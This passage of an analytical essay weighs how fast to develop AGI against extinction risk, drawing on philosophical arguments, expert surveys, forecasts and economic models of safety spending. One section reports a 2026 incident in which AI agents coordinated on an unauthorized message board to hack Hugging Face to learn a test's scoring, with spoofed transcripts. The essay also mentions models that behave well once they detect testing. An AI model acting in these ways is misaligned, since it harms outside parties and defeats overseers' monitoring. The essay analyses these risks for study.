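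Suppose later generations are no larger than ours but continue for a billion years, and a year of a possible person's life counts for only one hundred-thousandth of a year of a living person's. The future would still be worth about 10,000 years of life for each person alive today, far more than the 1,400 years each might gain from superintelligence. Anyone who gives possible people even this much weight, and accepts multiplying it by the number of years they could live, will therefore mostly favor safety.

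### What if the danger never passes?

David Thorstad, a philosopher who also doubts that a singularity is likely, raises an objection that doesn't depend on rejecting utilitarian arithmetic or the moral importance of possible people. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that people who think humanity faces a high risk of extinction should usually place less value on reducing that risk than people who think it is low.

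Suppose each century has the same value v and the same risk of extinction r. The expected value of the future is

v(1 − r) / r.

If the risk of extinction is 20% per century, the whole future is worth only four centuries. Removing this century's risk but not the later ones would gain only one century, because humanity would probably still go extinct in one of the centuries that followed. Lowering this century's risk by one percentage point would therefore be worth about five years, not ten million.

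Growth in the value of each century raises the value of reducing risk now by less than one might expect. Even if the tenth century from now were 100 times as valuable as this one and the hundredth 10,000 times as valuable, cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18% would be worth less than five times as much as this century.

Thorstad shows that cutting the risk has astronomical value only if what he calls the time of perils hypothesis is true, meaning that danger is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there. The next table gives the value of the same cut, from 20% to 18%, in centuries of human life.

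| Risk per century after the dangerous period | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

(One sentence in Thorstad's paper gives 160 centuries for a later risk of 0.1%, but his formula and table give 16.) Bostrom's billion-year future would need a later risk of about one in ten million per century.

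Thorstad sees little reason to expect such a fall in risk. People who think risk is high usually blame new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Some hope that humanity will become wiser or more united. Thorstad answers that several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so a single world state would be responsible for at most 20 times as many people as any of those countries is now. That might make it care up to 20 times as much about extinction, which is far from enough to reduce risk by the amount needed.

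This is a serious problem for arguments about asteroids or pandemics. It is less clear how serious it is for arguments about AGI, because Thorstad deliberately leaves aside the possibility that AI itself ends the dangerous period. In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering*, Brian Tomasik expects power to pass eventually to a single digital agent or a stable alliance of them. Because it would plan carefully and face no competitors, its chance of going extinct would be very small. If he is right, risk might stay low for millions of years after superintelligence arrives, but whoever or whatever is in charge at that point might also stay in charge.

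The forum post *Extinction risk and longtermism* also replies to Thorstad, quoting the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving for a billion years. If the probability is only one in 100,000, the expected length of the future is still 10,000 years, and reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of at least a century. Thorstad has greatly reduced Bostrom's number, but a ten-year delay that made AGI one percentage point safer would still be easy to justify.

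### A future of AI minds

Bostrom's argument concerns the survival of Earth-originating intelligent life, which might include AI systems. Some utilitarians therefore accuse people who support delay of favoring the human species. If AI systems took over, settled the galaxy and lived happily, an impartial utilitarian would have to count their happiness too, so human extinction would not mean the loss of everything of value.

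Such systems might not be happy, or conscious at all. Tomasik thinks it chauvinistic to deny morally relevant consciousness to an agent far more intelligent than we are. But he also quotes the philosopher Susan Schneider's suggestion that consciousness might be inefficient for a superintelligence, because humans seem to need it mainly for unfamiliar tasks and very little would be unfamiliar to a superintelligence. Tomasik partly agrees, since an AI whose only goal was making paperclips might fill planets with simple, repetitive factories that need few conscious minds.

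Placing value on a future run by misaligned AI also affects the timing less than one might expect. If that future would be 90% as valuable as one run by humans, preventing a takeover would save a tenth as much as it would if the AI future were worthless. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would then be worth a delay of one million years instead of ten million. The case for delay fails only if the AI future is expected to be almost exactly as good as the human one, or better. People who believe that have a consistent reason to oppose delay, although they still have to accept the deaths of everyone alive at the time.

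### Outcomes worse than extinction

If AI minds can be happy, they can also suffer, perhaps in far greater numbers than humans and animals ever have. Tomasik gives priority to preventing suffering over creating happiness. In an essay from 2014, last updated in 2019, he compares a "rogue" AI that has escaped human control with a "human-inspired" one that follows human values. His figures, which he calls made up, are in arbitrary units, with suffering as a negative number.

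| Source | Rogue AI | Human-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| Suffering in robot workers and parts of programs | −20 | −30 |
| Painful experiments and scientific simulations | −80 | −60 |
| Strange or extreme projects | −10 | – |
| Simulations people want for their own sake, such as violent games with conscious characters | – | −100 |
| Wild animals, real and simulated | – | −3.2 |
| Sadists with computing power | – | −15 |
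| Attempts to make the universe larger or longer-lasting | −100 | −70 |
| Unforeseen ways to reduce suffering | – | +50 |
| Total | −210 | −228 |

The gap between the totals means nothing, because Tomasik says the error bars are huge. Elsewhere in the essay, he writes that a first guess might favor human-inspired AI. It matters more that both totals are far below zero. Tomasik expects space settlement to increase suffering greatly, and he considers preventing a bad form of it far more important than preventing an extinction that leaves space empty. The trillions of future lives that make extinction so terrible for Bostrom are mostly a reason for Tomasik to worry. A person with his priorities could think the singularity would do more harm than good even if humans stay in control.

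He also worries about partial success in alignment. An AI with random goals has no reason to create beings like us. One that almost shares human values might try to create billions of happy simulated people, but simplify the simulations to save computing power and produce people with severe mental disorders instead. He thinks this danger may be greatest when safety research is advanced enough to bring an AI's goals close to human values but not to keep humans in control.

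A small chance of an outcome far worse than extinction can change the calculation. Suppose again that a good outcome is worth +100, extinction −100 and a world without AGI 0. Suppose also that an outcome 100 times as bad as extinction, worth −10,000, is possible, and that delay itself causes no loss.

| Choice | Good | Extinction | Far worse | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now, nothing worse than extinction possible | 60% | 40% | 0% | +20 |
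| Build now | 60% | 39% | 1% | −79 |
| Build in ten years | 70% | 29% | 1% | −59 |
| Build in ten years, after also halving the worst risk | 70% | 29.5% | 0.5% | −9.5 |

A 1% chance of the worst outcome is enough to make an otherwise worthwhile project not worth starting. Cutting extinction risk by ten percentage points raises the expected value by 20, but cutting the chance of the worst outcome by just half a percentage point raises it by almost 50. Tomasik's worry about near misses fits the same framework. If safety work raised the chance of success from 60% to 80% but also raised the chance of the worst outcome from 0.1% to 0.6%, the expected value would fall from about 10 to about 1.

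The result depends on the worst future being more bad than the best future is good. If the best future were worth +10,000, a 1% chance of −10,000 would barely matter. So people who think great happiness can make up for great suffering can stay close to Bostrom's conclusion, while those who think it can't will lean towards Tomasik's. Never building AGI may not be worth exactly 0 either, since people could spread suffering through space by other means.

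Tomasik thinks slower progress towards AGI is probably better. In *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive Sum Project*, he argues that teams in an arms race build whatever can win and are less likely to add safeguards against suffering inside their systems. He also argues that restraining the race would give people with different values time to compromise, so every side could expect to benefit.

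Yet Tomasik puts his effort elsewhere. He gives 10 out of 10 to research on whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering, and the same score to designing AI that does little harm if control fails, such as an AI with a goal it can complete before shutting down. He gives ordinary work on controlling AI a 4. Hardly anyone else was working on the worst outcomes, whereas he expected AI control to attract a lot of money eventually. Delaying AGI wouldn't by itself reduce the suffering an out-of-control system would cause. He admits that a developer able to stop an AI from spreading through space could probably control it in other ways too, so such designs may be useful in fewer cases than his score suggests.

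He also advised against lobbying for restrictions on AI developers or trying to slow them down, because he wanted them as allies and doubted that governments could control the technology. He gave this advice partly because no project looked likely to produce anything dangerous within a decade or two, and his median estimate put human-level AI about 90 years away. AI now does part of AI research, so those timelines no longer support his advice. He also acknowledged that developers themselves might one day want governments to restrict them.

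## How likely is a bad outcome, and how soon could it come?

Every calculation so far depends on the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe, which people in the field call "P(doom)". Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99% and Yann LeCun at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). Most AI researchers are in between, and their answers depend a good deal on the wording of the question.

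### What AI researchers answered

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a late 2023 survey of people who had published at six leading AI venues in the previous year. About 15% of those contacted took part, or 2,778 people. Nearly all of them answered a question about the long-run effects of "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Most also answered one of three questions about extinction.

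| Outcome to estimate | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-level machine intelligence has extremely bad long-run effects, such as human extinction | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or such disempowerment | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

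Depending on the question, between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents gave these outcomes at least a 10% chance. The highest share came from the question about extinction caused by losing control of AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause extinction, so this outcome can't be more likely than extinction from AI overall, but its median estimate was twice as high. The 2022 survey showed the same pattern. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but describing a specific cause probably makes an outcome seem more likely.

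The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high figures, and which one we use matters for policy. If we put the actual death rate into Bostrom's timing formula and let safety improve by 10% a year, a starting risk of 5% means launching at once, while a starting risk of 16% means waiting about nine years.

Forecasters with a strong record on other subjects gave much lower figures. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median superforecaster (someone who has done exceptionally well in forecasting contests) put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The median AI expert put it at 3%. Participants spent months reading each other's arguments, but their estimates hardly converged.

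The institute's researchers also found a far larger effect of wording among college graduates, whose estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the question included the odds of other rare events as examples. Grace and colleagues expect a smaller effect among AI researchers, partly because those who had thought more about the risks gave higher figures. But people who are already worried have more reason to think about the risks, so their higher figures don't show that studying the subject raises a person's estimate.

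Estimates also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey that put nearly the same question to the audience at a Harvard event on AI existential risk. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, about three times that of the AI researchers. Part of the gap may come from changes in the wording and two more years of AI progress, but people who choose to attend an event about extinction are not typical.

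AI researchers disagreed about how fast AI should advance. When Grace and colleagues asked which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster, 35% slower and 27% no change. They agreed more on safety research, which 70% wanted society to prioritize more.

### Why nobody can check these numbers

Estimates of extinction risk can't be checked the way weather forecasts can. A forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain hundreds of times, so anyone can count how often it rained, but there is no such record for extinction, and nobody would be left to record one. Survival is also weak evidence. Suppose two people think the risk is spread evenly over a century, but one puts the total at 20% and the other at 1%. The first gives humanity a 97.8% chance of surviving the first ten years and the second gives it 99.9%, so surviving those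 years would hardly favor either estimate.

Forecasts of what AI can do are easier to check. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had mostly overestimated it a little. This is a reason to discount superforecasters' predictions that AGI is far off. It is a weaker reason to discount their 0.38% estimate, since someone can be wrong about how fast AI will improve and right that people will be able to control it.

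Estimates are most useful for choosing a speed when they compare the risk at different speeds. *How to pace the US frontier*, by AI Futures, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, makes this comparison in a hypothetical example. At full speed, AI goes from automating all coding to beating top human experts at almost every intellectual task in a year and a half. The example puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% in that case, and at about 40% if regulators hold each company's risk below a set limit. With three companies at the frontier, the lower figure still means that each one runs a risk of about 1% a month.

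AI Futures offers the 75% only "for the sake of example" and is highly uncertain about both takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment, so the figure is not the group's forecast. The example is still useful because it shows how much slowing down would gain, which in this case is 35 points.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

People who give high estimates of the risk usually argue that developers can't reliably give an AI system the goals they want, and that a failure by a sufficiently capable system would be irreversible. Yudkowsky and Soares base their call for a ban on the same two claims.

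Many AI researchers accept at least part of the first claim. Grace and colleagues asked respondents about the computer scientist Stuart Russell's version of the problem, that an advanced AI will do what people literally ask for, which may not be what they want. About 54% called it very important or among the most important problems in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. Their median P(doom) was 5% or 10%, so many of them must expect that somebody will solve the problem in time or that people will survive the failures.

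People with low estimates mostly expect development to be gradual and mistakes to be correctable. They argue that each model is only somewhat more capable than the last, so developers see each kind of failure while it is still small. They also argue that a company can't sell a system that ignores its customers. Cars and medicines became safer in roughly this way.

Moderate disagreements about each step can produce a large disagreement about the result. An optimist might put the chance that an advanced AI gets the wrong goals at 50%, the chance that nobody notices in time at 20%, and the chance that people then can't recover at 50%. Multiplying these gives 5%. A pessimist who says 90%, 80% and 90% gets about 65%. The middle step probably matters most, because gradual development helps only if the warning signs are visible. If a system behaves well during tests because it can tell they are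 tests, developers may see no small failures before a large one.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* adds that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, know little about basic AI safety concepts. They may therefore give low estimates because they haven't considered the argument for existential risk, not because they have found a mistake in it.

### Thorstad's case against an intelligence explosion

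Gradual correction is much harder if AI improves itself faster than people can react. David Thorstad, the philosopher who questioned the astronomical value of reducing extinction risk, thinks such rapid self-improvement is very unlikely. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but doubts that it would then quickly become hundreds or thousands of times more intelligent than people.

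If intelligence doubled every two years, which we would normally call fast, it would still take twenty years to grow a thousandfold. That is too slow for the hypothesis, so many of its supporters assume that the growth rate itself keeps rising. In a model Bostrom published in 2014, intelligence takes 7.5 months to double the first time. It has grown a thousandfold just before the end of month 18, and it approaches infinity at the end of that month.

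Thorstad points out that such growth often stops. The world's population grew so quickly in the twentieth century that a 1960 model predicted it would become infinite by 2026. Growth has slowed since then, and in 2019 the United Nations projected that the population would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

He expects AI research to slow down too, because good ideas become harder to find. After adjusting for inflation, a billion dollars of drug research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one in the 2000s. Computer chips improved at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014, but only because companies spent far more on research as it became eighteen times less productive.

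This is good evidence about research done by people. But unlike a better drug, which doesn't speed up drug research, better AI can speed up AI research. Suppose AI's abilities take 12 months to double, and each doubling makes research twice as fast. If every new doubling needs 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next two take 9 months and then less than 7, and in theory infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. If every new doubling needs three times as much work, the next two take 18 months and then 27, so progress slows down even though AI is doing the research. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, and progress speeds up only if AI gets better at finding them faster than they get harder to find.

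Measurements from 2026 count somewhat against Thorstad's view. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR assessed Anthropic's progress at about twice its earlier pace and found no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop it from accelerating further. METR also measures time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. From 2019 through 2025, time horizons doubled a little less than twice a year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found in November that they were doubling about every 3.6 months. The growth rate itself has therefore risen, as the explosion models require.

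But a system that can handle a task twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent. METR's main measure covers tasks with checkable answers, and models did worse where success depended on judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff didn't find any of them useful. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, so self-improvement may stall at that step.

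AI models also seem much less capable in everyday work at AI companies than in tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from METR's data with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. The extrapolated length of tasks that models can complete 80% of the time was 33 times what OpenAI found in its own work and 41 times what Google found. Naam had no comparable data from Anthropic, where METR reported the acceleration.

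The evidence so far counts against Thorstad's expectation of diminishing returns, but it is far from showing that growth will continue until AI is a thousand times more intelligent than people. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey was also cautious, giving a 10% chance that AI would be vastly better than humans two years after high-level machine intelligence arrived, and 60% after thirty years. Even if Thorstad is right, a catastrophe might not require an intelligence explosion, because millions of copies of an AI that only matched the best human experts could be very hard to stop.

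### What AI systems did in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two METR staff members and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research then spent six days at OpenAI studying how the agents behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorized message board.

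noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* gives the scale. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. METR's reconstruction suggests that they wanted to understand how a test called ExploitGym calculated their scores. About 7% of the transcripts that the investigators examined were spoofed, so they couldn't simply trust the written record.

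Pessimists can point out that the agents attacked an outside company for the sake of a test score, without hatred or any grand plan, and that hundreds of them cooperated despite measures meant to keep them apart. Optimists can answer that the harm was far from catastrophic and that outsiders could examine the attack within weeks. Both are right, so the incident should change most people's estimates only moderately. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, and who thinks such an incident is twice as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, should move to about 18%.

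Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that the company's own models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe misalignment is very unlikely to have escaped notice, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from the misalignment that remains. The company rated the risk of such harm "low", up from "very low" in its previous report (ai.rud.is, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, 2026).

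In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) checked this argument for METR in October. They relied entirely on the internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to alignment training and safeguards, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

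METR's other reviews of Anthropic follow a similar pattern. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but only because of evidence from outside Anthropic's report. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with too few participants, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR again found the catastrophic risk low but thought the July models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

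If models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, that safety will disappear as they improve. A time horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows tenfold in a year, so a "low" rating for the models of July 2026 gives little reassurance about the models of July 2027.

### When AGI might arrive

Forecasts of AGI's arrival differ partly because forecasters have different milestones in mind.

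| Who made the forecast, and when | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2047 |
| A smaller group in the same survey | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 50% chance by 2116 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts, spring 2026 | AI outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Median of 2050, assuming it happens this century |
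| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | Median of 2047, with the same assumption |
| Demis Hassabis, 2026 | AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal AGI" | 65% chance before 2028 |

The two 2023 forecasts, for all tasks and for all occupations, are almost 70 years apart, even though an occupation is more or less a collection of tasks. Another change of wording roughly doubled the time forecast for all tasks. People who named the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task gave dates about 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years implied about 34. Opinion also changed quickly, with the combined forecast for all tasks moving 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

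The Forecasting Research Institute published its panel results in June 2026, in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The medians would be later if they included the possibility that AI won't reach the milestone this century. The milestone is also demanding, since an AI that outperformed top professionals in all but one occupation wouldn't qualify.

Legg called his 65% estimate provisional. "Minimal AGI" means roughly an AI that can do the intellectual tasks an ordinary person can do. Hassabis has a higher bar in mind, and Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* that Hassabis has proposed an "Einstein Test" for it. Both men help run a company that is trying to build AGI. Todd found that what AI company leaders expected within six months usually took six to 18 months. Nobody has shown that the same correction works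 for longer forecasts, but if it did, Hassabis's two to three years would become two to nine years.

Even short-term forecasts can be hard to score. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a January forecast that the best time horizon on software tasks would be about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and the forecast already looked much too low. But the plausible range for that model ran from 5 to 66 hours, because METR had too few long tasks to test it properly. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured horizons of up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. That is close to Cotra's original number, but the tasks had changed, so nobody can say exactly how good the forecast was.

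### What an early or late arrival changes

If AGI is close, safety researchers have little time to reduce the risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 50% today and their work cuts the remaining risk by 5% each year. The chance would still be about 43% after three years, but about 15% by 2050. Safety work may not make such steady progress.

Governments would also have little time. A treaty that takes five years to negotiate would come too late for a system that arrives in two. People who believe Legg's forecast therefore have reason to prefer measures that could start almost immediately, even crude ones such as a temporary halt, over better rules that would take years to agree on.

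If AGI is decades away, slowing development now would achieve less. Researchers would spend the extra time studying systems that may have little in common with the eventual AGI. Governments would have to maintain their limits for decades while chips became cheaper and more countries became able to build AGI. People would go without useful AI in the meantime. It would make more sense to fund basic safety research now and save the strictest limits for the years when they would matter most.

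Governments that don't know when AGI will arrive can give more weight to an early date when they prepare. If they prepare for 2050 and it comes in 2028, they may not get another chance, whereas if they prepare too early, they can relax the rules and keep the institutions. But strict limits imposed too early can also reduce public support for later ones. Voters who gave up better medicine and higher incomes because of a danger that didn't appear in 2028 may be unwilling to do so again in 2045, when the danger could be real.

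## How much risk is faster growth worth, and how much should be spent on safety?

Slowing AI down could deprive people of income as well as years of life. If AI made the economy grow by 10% a year, five times the usual American rate, incomes would double about every seven years, and a long pause would leave people much poorer than they could have been. Economists have worked out what chance of extinction such growth would justify, and how much a society should spend to reduce that chance.

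### Jones's gamble

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones imagines a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run a powerful AI. While it runs, each person's yearly consumption grows at a rate g, but each year the AI also has a probability δ of killing everyone. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity has survived is e^(−δT). If humanity survives, consumption stays at the new level forever.

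To compare growth with death, Jones needs the value of a year of life, v, measured in years of consumption. A year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000, so v is about 6. Running the AI for one more year loses δ × v and gains g, so the planner should stop when

v = g / δ.

If growth (g) is 10% and risk (δ) is 1%, the AI should run until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption. If δ is 2%, it should run only until a year of life is worth five. A year of life is already worth more than five years of consumption, so in that case the planner should never switch the AI on. Jones calls both risk figures "completely made up", yet raising δ from 1% to 2% reverses the recommendation.

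How long it takes v to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Jones uses a standard utility function, which turns consumption c into well-being:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or ū + ln c when γ = 1.

Death counts as zero, and the constant ū makes life better than death. The curvature, γ, sets how fast the value of extra consumption falls as consumption rises. If today's American consumption is 1, then v is 6 + ln c when γ is 1, and 7c − 1 when γ is 2. Consumption must grow 55-fold for v to reach 10 when γ is 1, but only by 57% when γ is 2. The table assumes 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk.

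| Curvature γ | Years the AI runs | Final consumption, as a multiple of today's | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55 | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 | 2% |

When γ is 2, an average American's well-being is already 6 on a scale that can never go above 7. Unlimited wealth would add one point and death would take away six, so a fairly comfortable person has little reason to risk death for more wealth. When γ is 1, well-being has no upper limit, and each doubling of consumption adds the same amount.

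Poorer people have more to gain from faster growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American would accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, while someone who consumes twice as much as the average would accept less than 0.8%. This assumes that the poor get their share of the growth.

### Longer lives change the answer

In Jones's second model, the planner takes the whole risk at once, when the AI is switched on. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. A successful AI raises growth to 10% or, in the most extreme case, immediately makes consumption infinite. It may also halve the death rate. The table shows the largest chance of extinction the planner should accept.

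| Curvature γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption adds surprisingly little to well-being when γ is 2 or 3. Raising well-being from 6 to 7 would justify a 14% risk of extinction if people otherwise stayed at 6. But ordinary growth would take them part of the way, which halves the justified risk to about 7%. If γ is 1, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. Jones finds this unappealing and notes that most economists use values above 1.

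Better medicine matters far more. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy from 100 to 200 years, and in the model an extra year of life is worth as much as the year before it. Even after Jones discounts the future by 1% a year, halving the death rate makes a person's expected remaining life worth a third more, which alone justifies a 25% risk of extinction. Huge gains in life expectancy also explain the high thresholds in Bostrom's model of people alive today.

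Jones's planner therefore accepts a large risk mostly to lengthen lives. If medicine could progress without such a dangerous system, the case for hurrying would be weaker, as with Bostrom's launch dates, and the acceptable risk would be closer to the 2% to 7% in the first two columns. Jones leaves out the option of waiting for a safer AI, but says delay may be best while safety work can still lower the risk. A forum post that extends the model, *‘The AI Dilemma’*, adds the option to pause. Its author corrected a programming error in August 2025 and then found that pausing was best in some cases.

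The model's most surprising result is that giving more weight to the future can raise the acceptable risk. If AI brings infinite consumption but doesn't lengthen lives, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk with γ at 2 from 7.1% to 3.1%, as someone who cares about later generations would expect. But if AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too. This assumes that the death rate would never fall without AI. If people would reach the same death rate a century later by other means, AI's benefit would last only a century, and it would make no sense to risk the whole future for that.

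Jones also counts extinction as one death for each living person. As in Bostrom's life-expectancy model, a 10% chance that everyone dies is then as bad as the certain death of 10% of people. Jones acknowledges that many people would disagree, and their view could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

### What safety is worth

In a second paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will build advanced AI and asks how much a country should pay to make it safer. The calculation starts from the value of a statistical life, which US agencies put at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. This value is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their risk of dying. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a one-in-10,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

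By the same reasoning, each American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of extinction. That is more than a year's economic output (GDP) per person, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to between 5% and 6% of GDP a year, without counting future generations. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when the mortality risk was about 0.3%, though Jones doesn't claim that 4% was the right amount.

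The $100,000 is the value of removing the whole risk, so the right budget depends on how much of the risk spending can remove. In Jones's main example, a 1% risk of extinction arrives after ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending equal to one year's GDP would halve the removable part, a second such sum would halve what was left, and so on. In the model, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. That adds up to 1.58 years of GDP, which removes two-thirds of the removable part and lowers the total risk from 1% to 0.67%.

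Recommended spending falls to 8.3% of GDP a year if the starting risk is 0.5%, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk. It rises to 29.5% if people also care about one future generation as large as their own. Jones ran ten million simulations with starting risks between 0% and 2% and a wide range of values for the other assumptions. Recommended spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year, but it was zero in a third of the simulations.

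These recommendations are too high by Jones's own value of life. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years comes to about $134,000 a person. It lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The formula seems to subtract the consumption people give up in one year but count the safety they buy over all ten. If it subtracted all ten years of consumption, the best budget in the main example would be zero, and spending would be worthwhile only if the starting risk was above about 2%. Enormous budgets can still make sense if the risk is larger than Jones assumed. With a starting risk of 5%, a common median answer among AI researchers, the corrected formula gives a budget of 8% or 9% of GDP a year.

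They also depend on how much safety spending lowers the risk, which nobody has measured. In Jones's main example, the first $1 billion lowers the chance of extinction by about one in eight million. With a life valued at $10 million, Americans would break even if that spending lowered the chance by about one in 3.4 million, and people elsewhere would also benefit. So the first billion would need to be only about two and a half times as effective as Jones assumed to be worth spending. That seems quite likely, because a small field can start with its most promising projects.

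Actual spending is tiny by comparison. Toby Ord estimated in 2020 that about $100 million a year was spent specifically on reducing existential risks of every kind. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024) argues that this probably greatly understates what society gives up for safety, because it leaves out both work that also serves other purposes and income lost to regulation. Even so, 1% of US GDP is about $290 billion, nearly 3,000 times Ord's figure. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) concludes that current work on AI safety is insufficient for the size of the risk.

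The forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) claims a shortfall of more than a thousandfold (an OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten). This estimate is based on taking Jones's percentages at face value. The case for a tenfold increase is much stronger, since it requires only that the next few billion dollars be useful. A thousandfold increase would require hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of good projects and people able to carry them out.

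AI companies have too little reason to spend this money themselves, because most of the people they would protect are neither their customers nor their shareholders. Jones suggests studying a tax on AI chips that would pay for safety research.

### Could faster growth make the world safer?

Growth might eventually reduce the danger if richer people are willing to pay more for safety. *Existential risk and growth* (Aschenbrenner, 2020) argues that as people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose by dying. The risk of catastrophe would therefore rise at first, as technology becomes more dangerous, and then fall as society spends more on safety. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, and some have found a similar one for pollution.

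Aschenbrenner suggests that humanity may be near the point of highest risk, able to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on preventing that. If so, faster growth would make each year more dangerous for a while. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that it could still reduce total risk because there would be fewer dangerous years.

Thorstad considers this the best argument that the danger will pass, according to a forum *Summary* of *High risk, low reward*. But he objects that in Aschenbrenner's model the danger comes from consumption, while the most worrying risks seem to come from technology. The economist Philip Trammell and Aschenbrenner have since built a model in which danger depends directly on technology, and they believe it answers the objection.

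In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, the level of technology, A, sets the most that people could consume. Society consumes a share x of that and gives up the rest for safety. The yearly risk of catastrophe is

δ = kA^α x^β,

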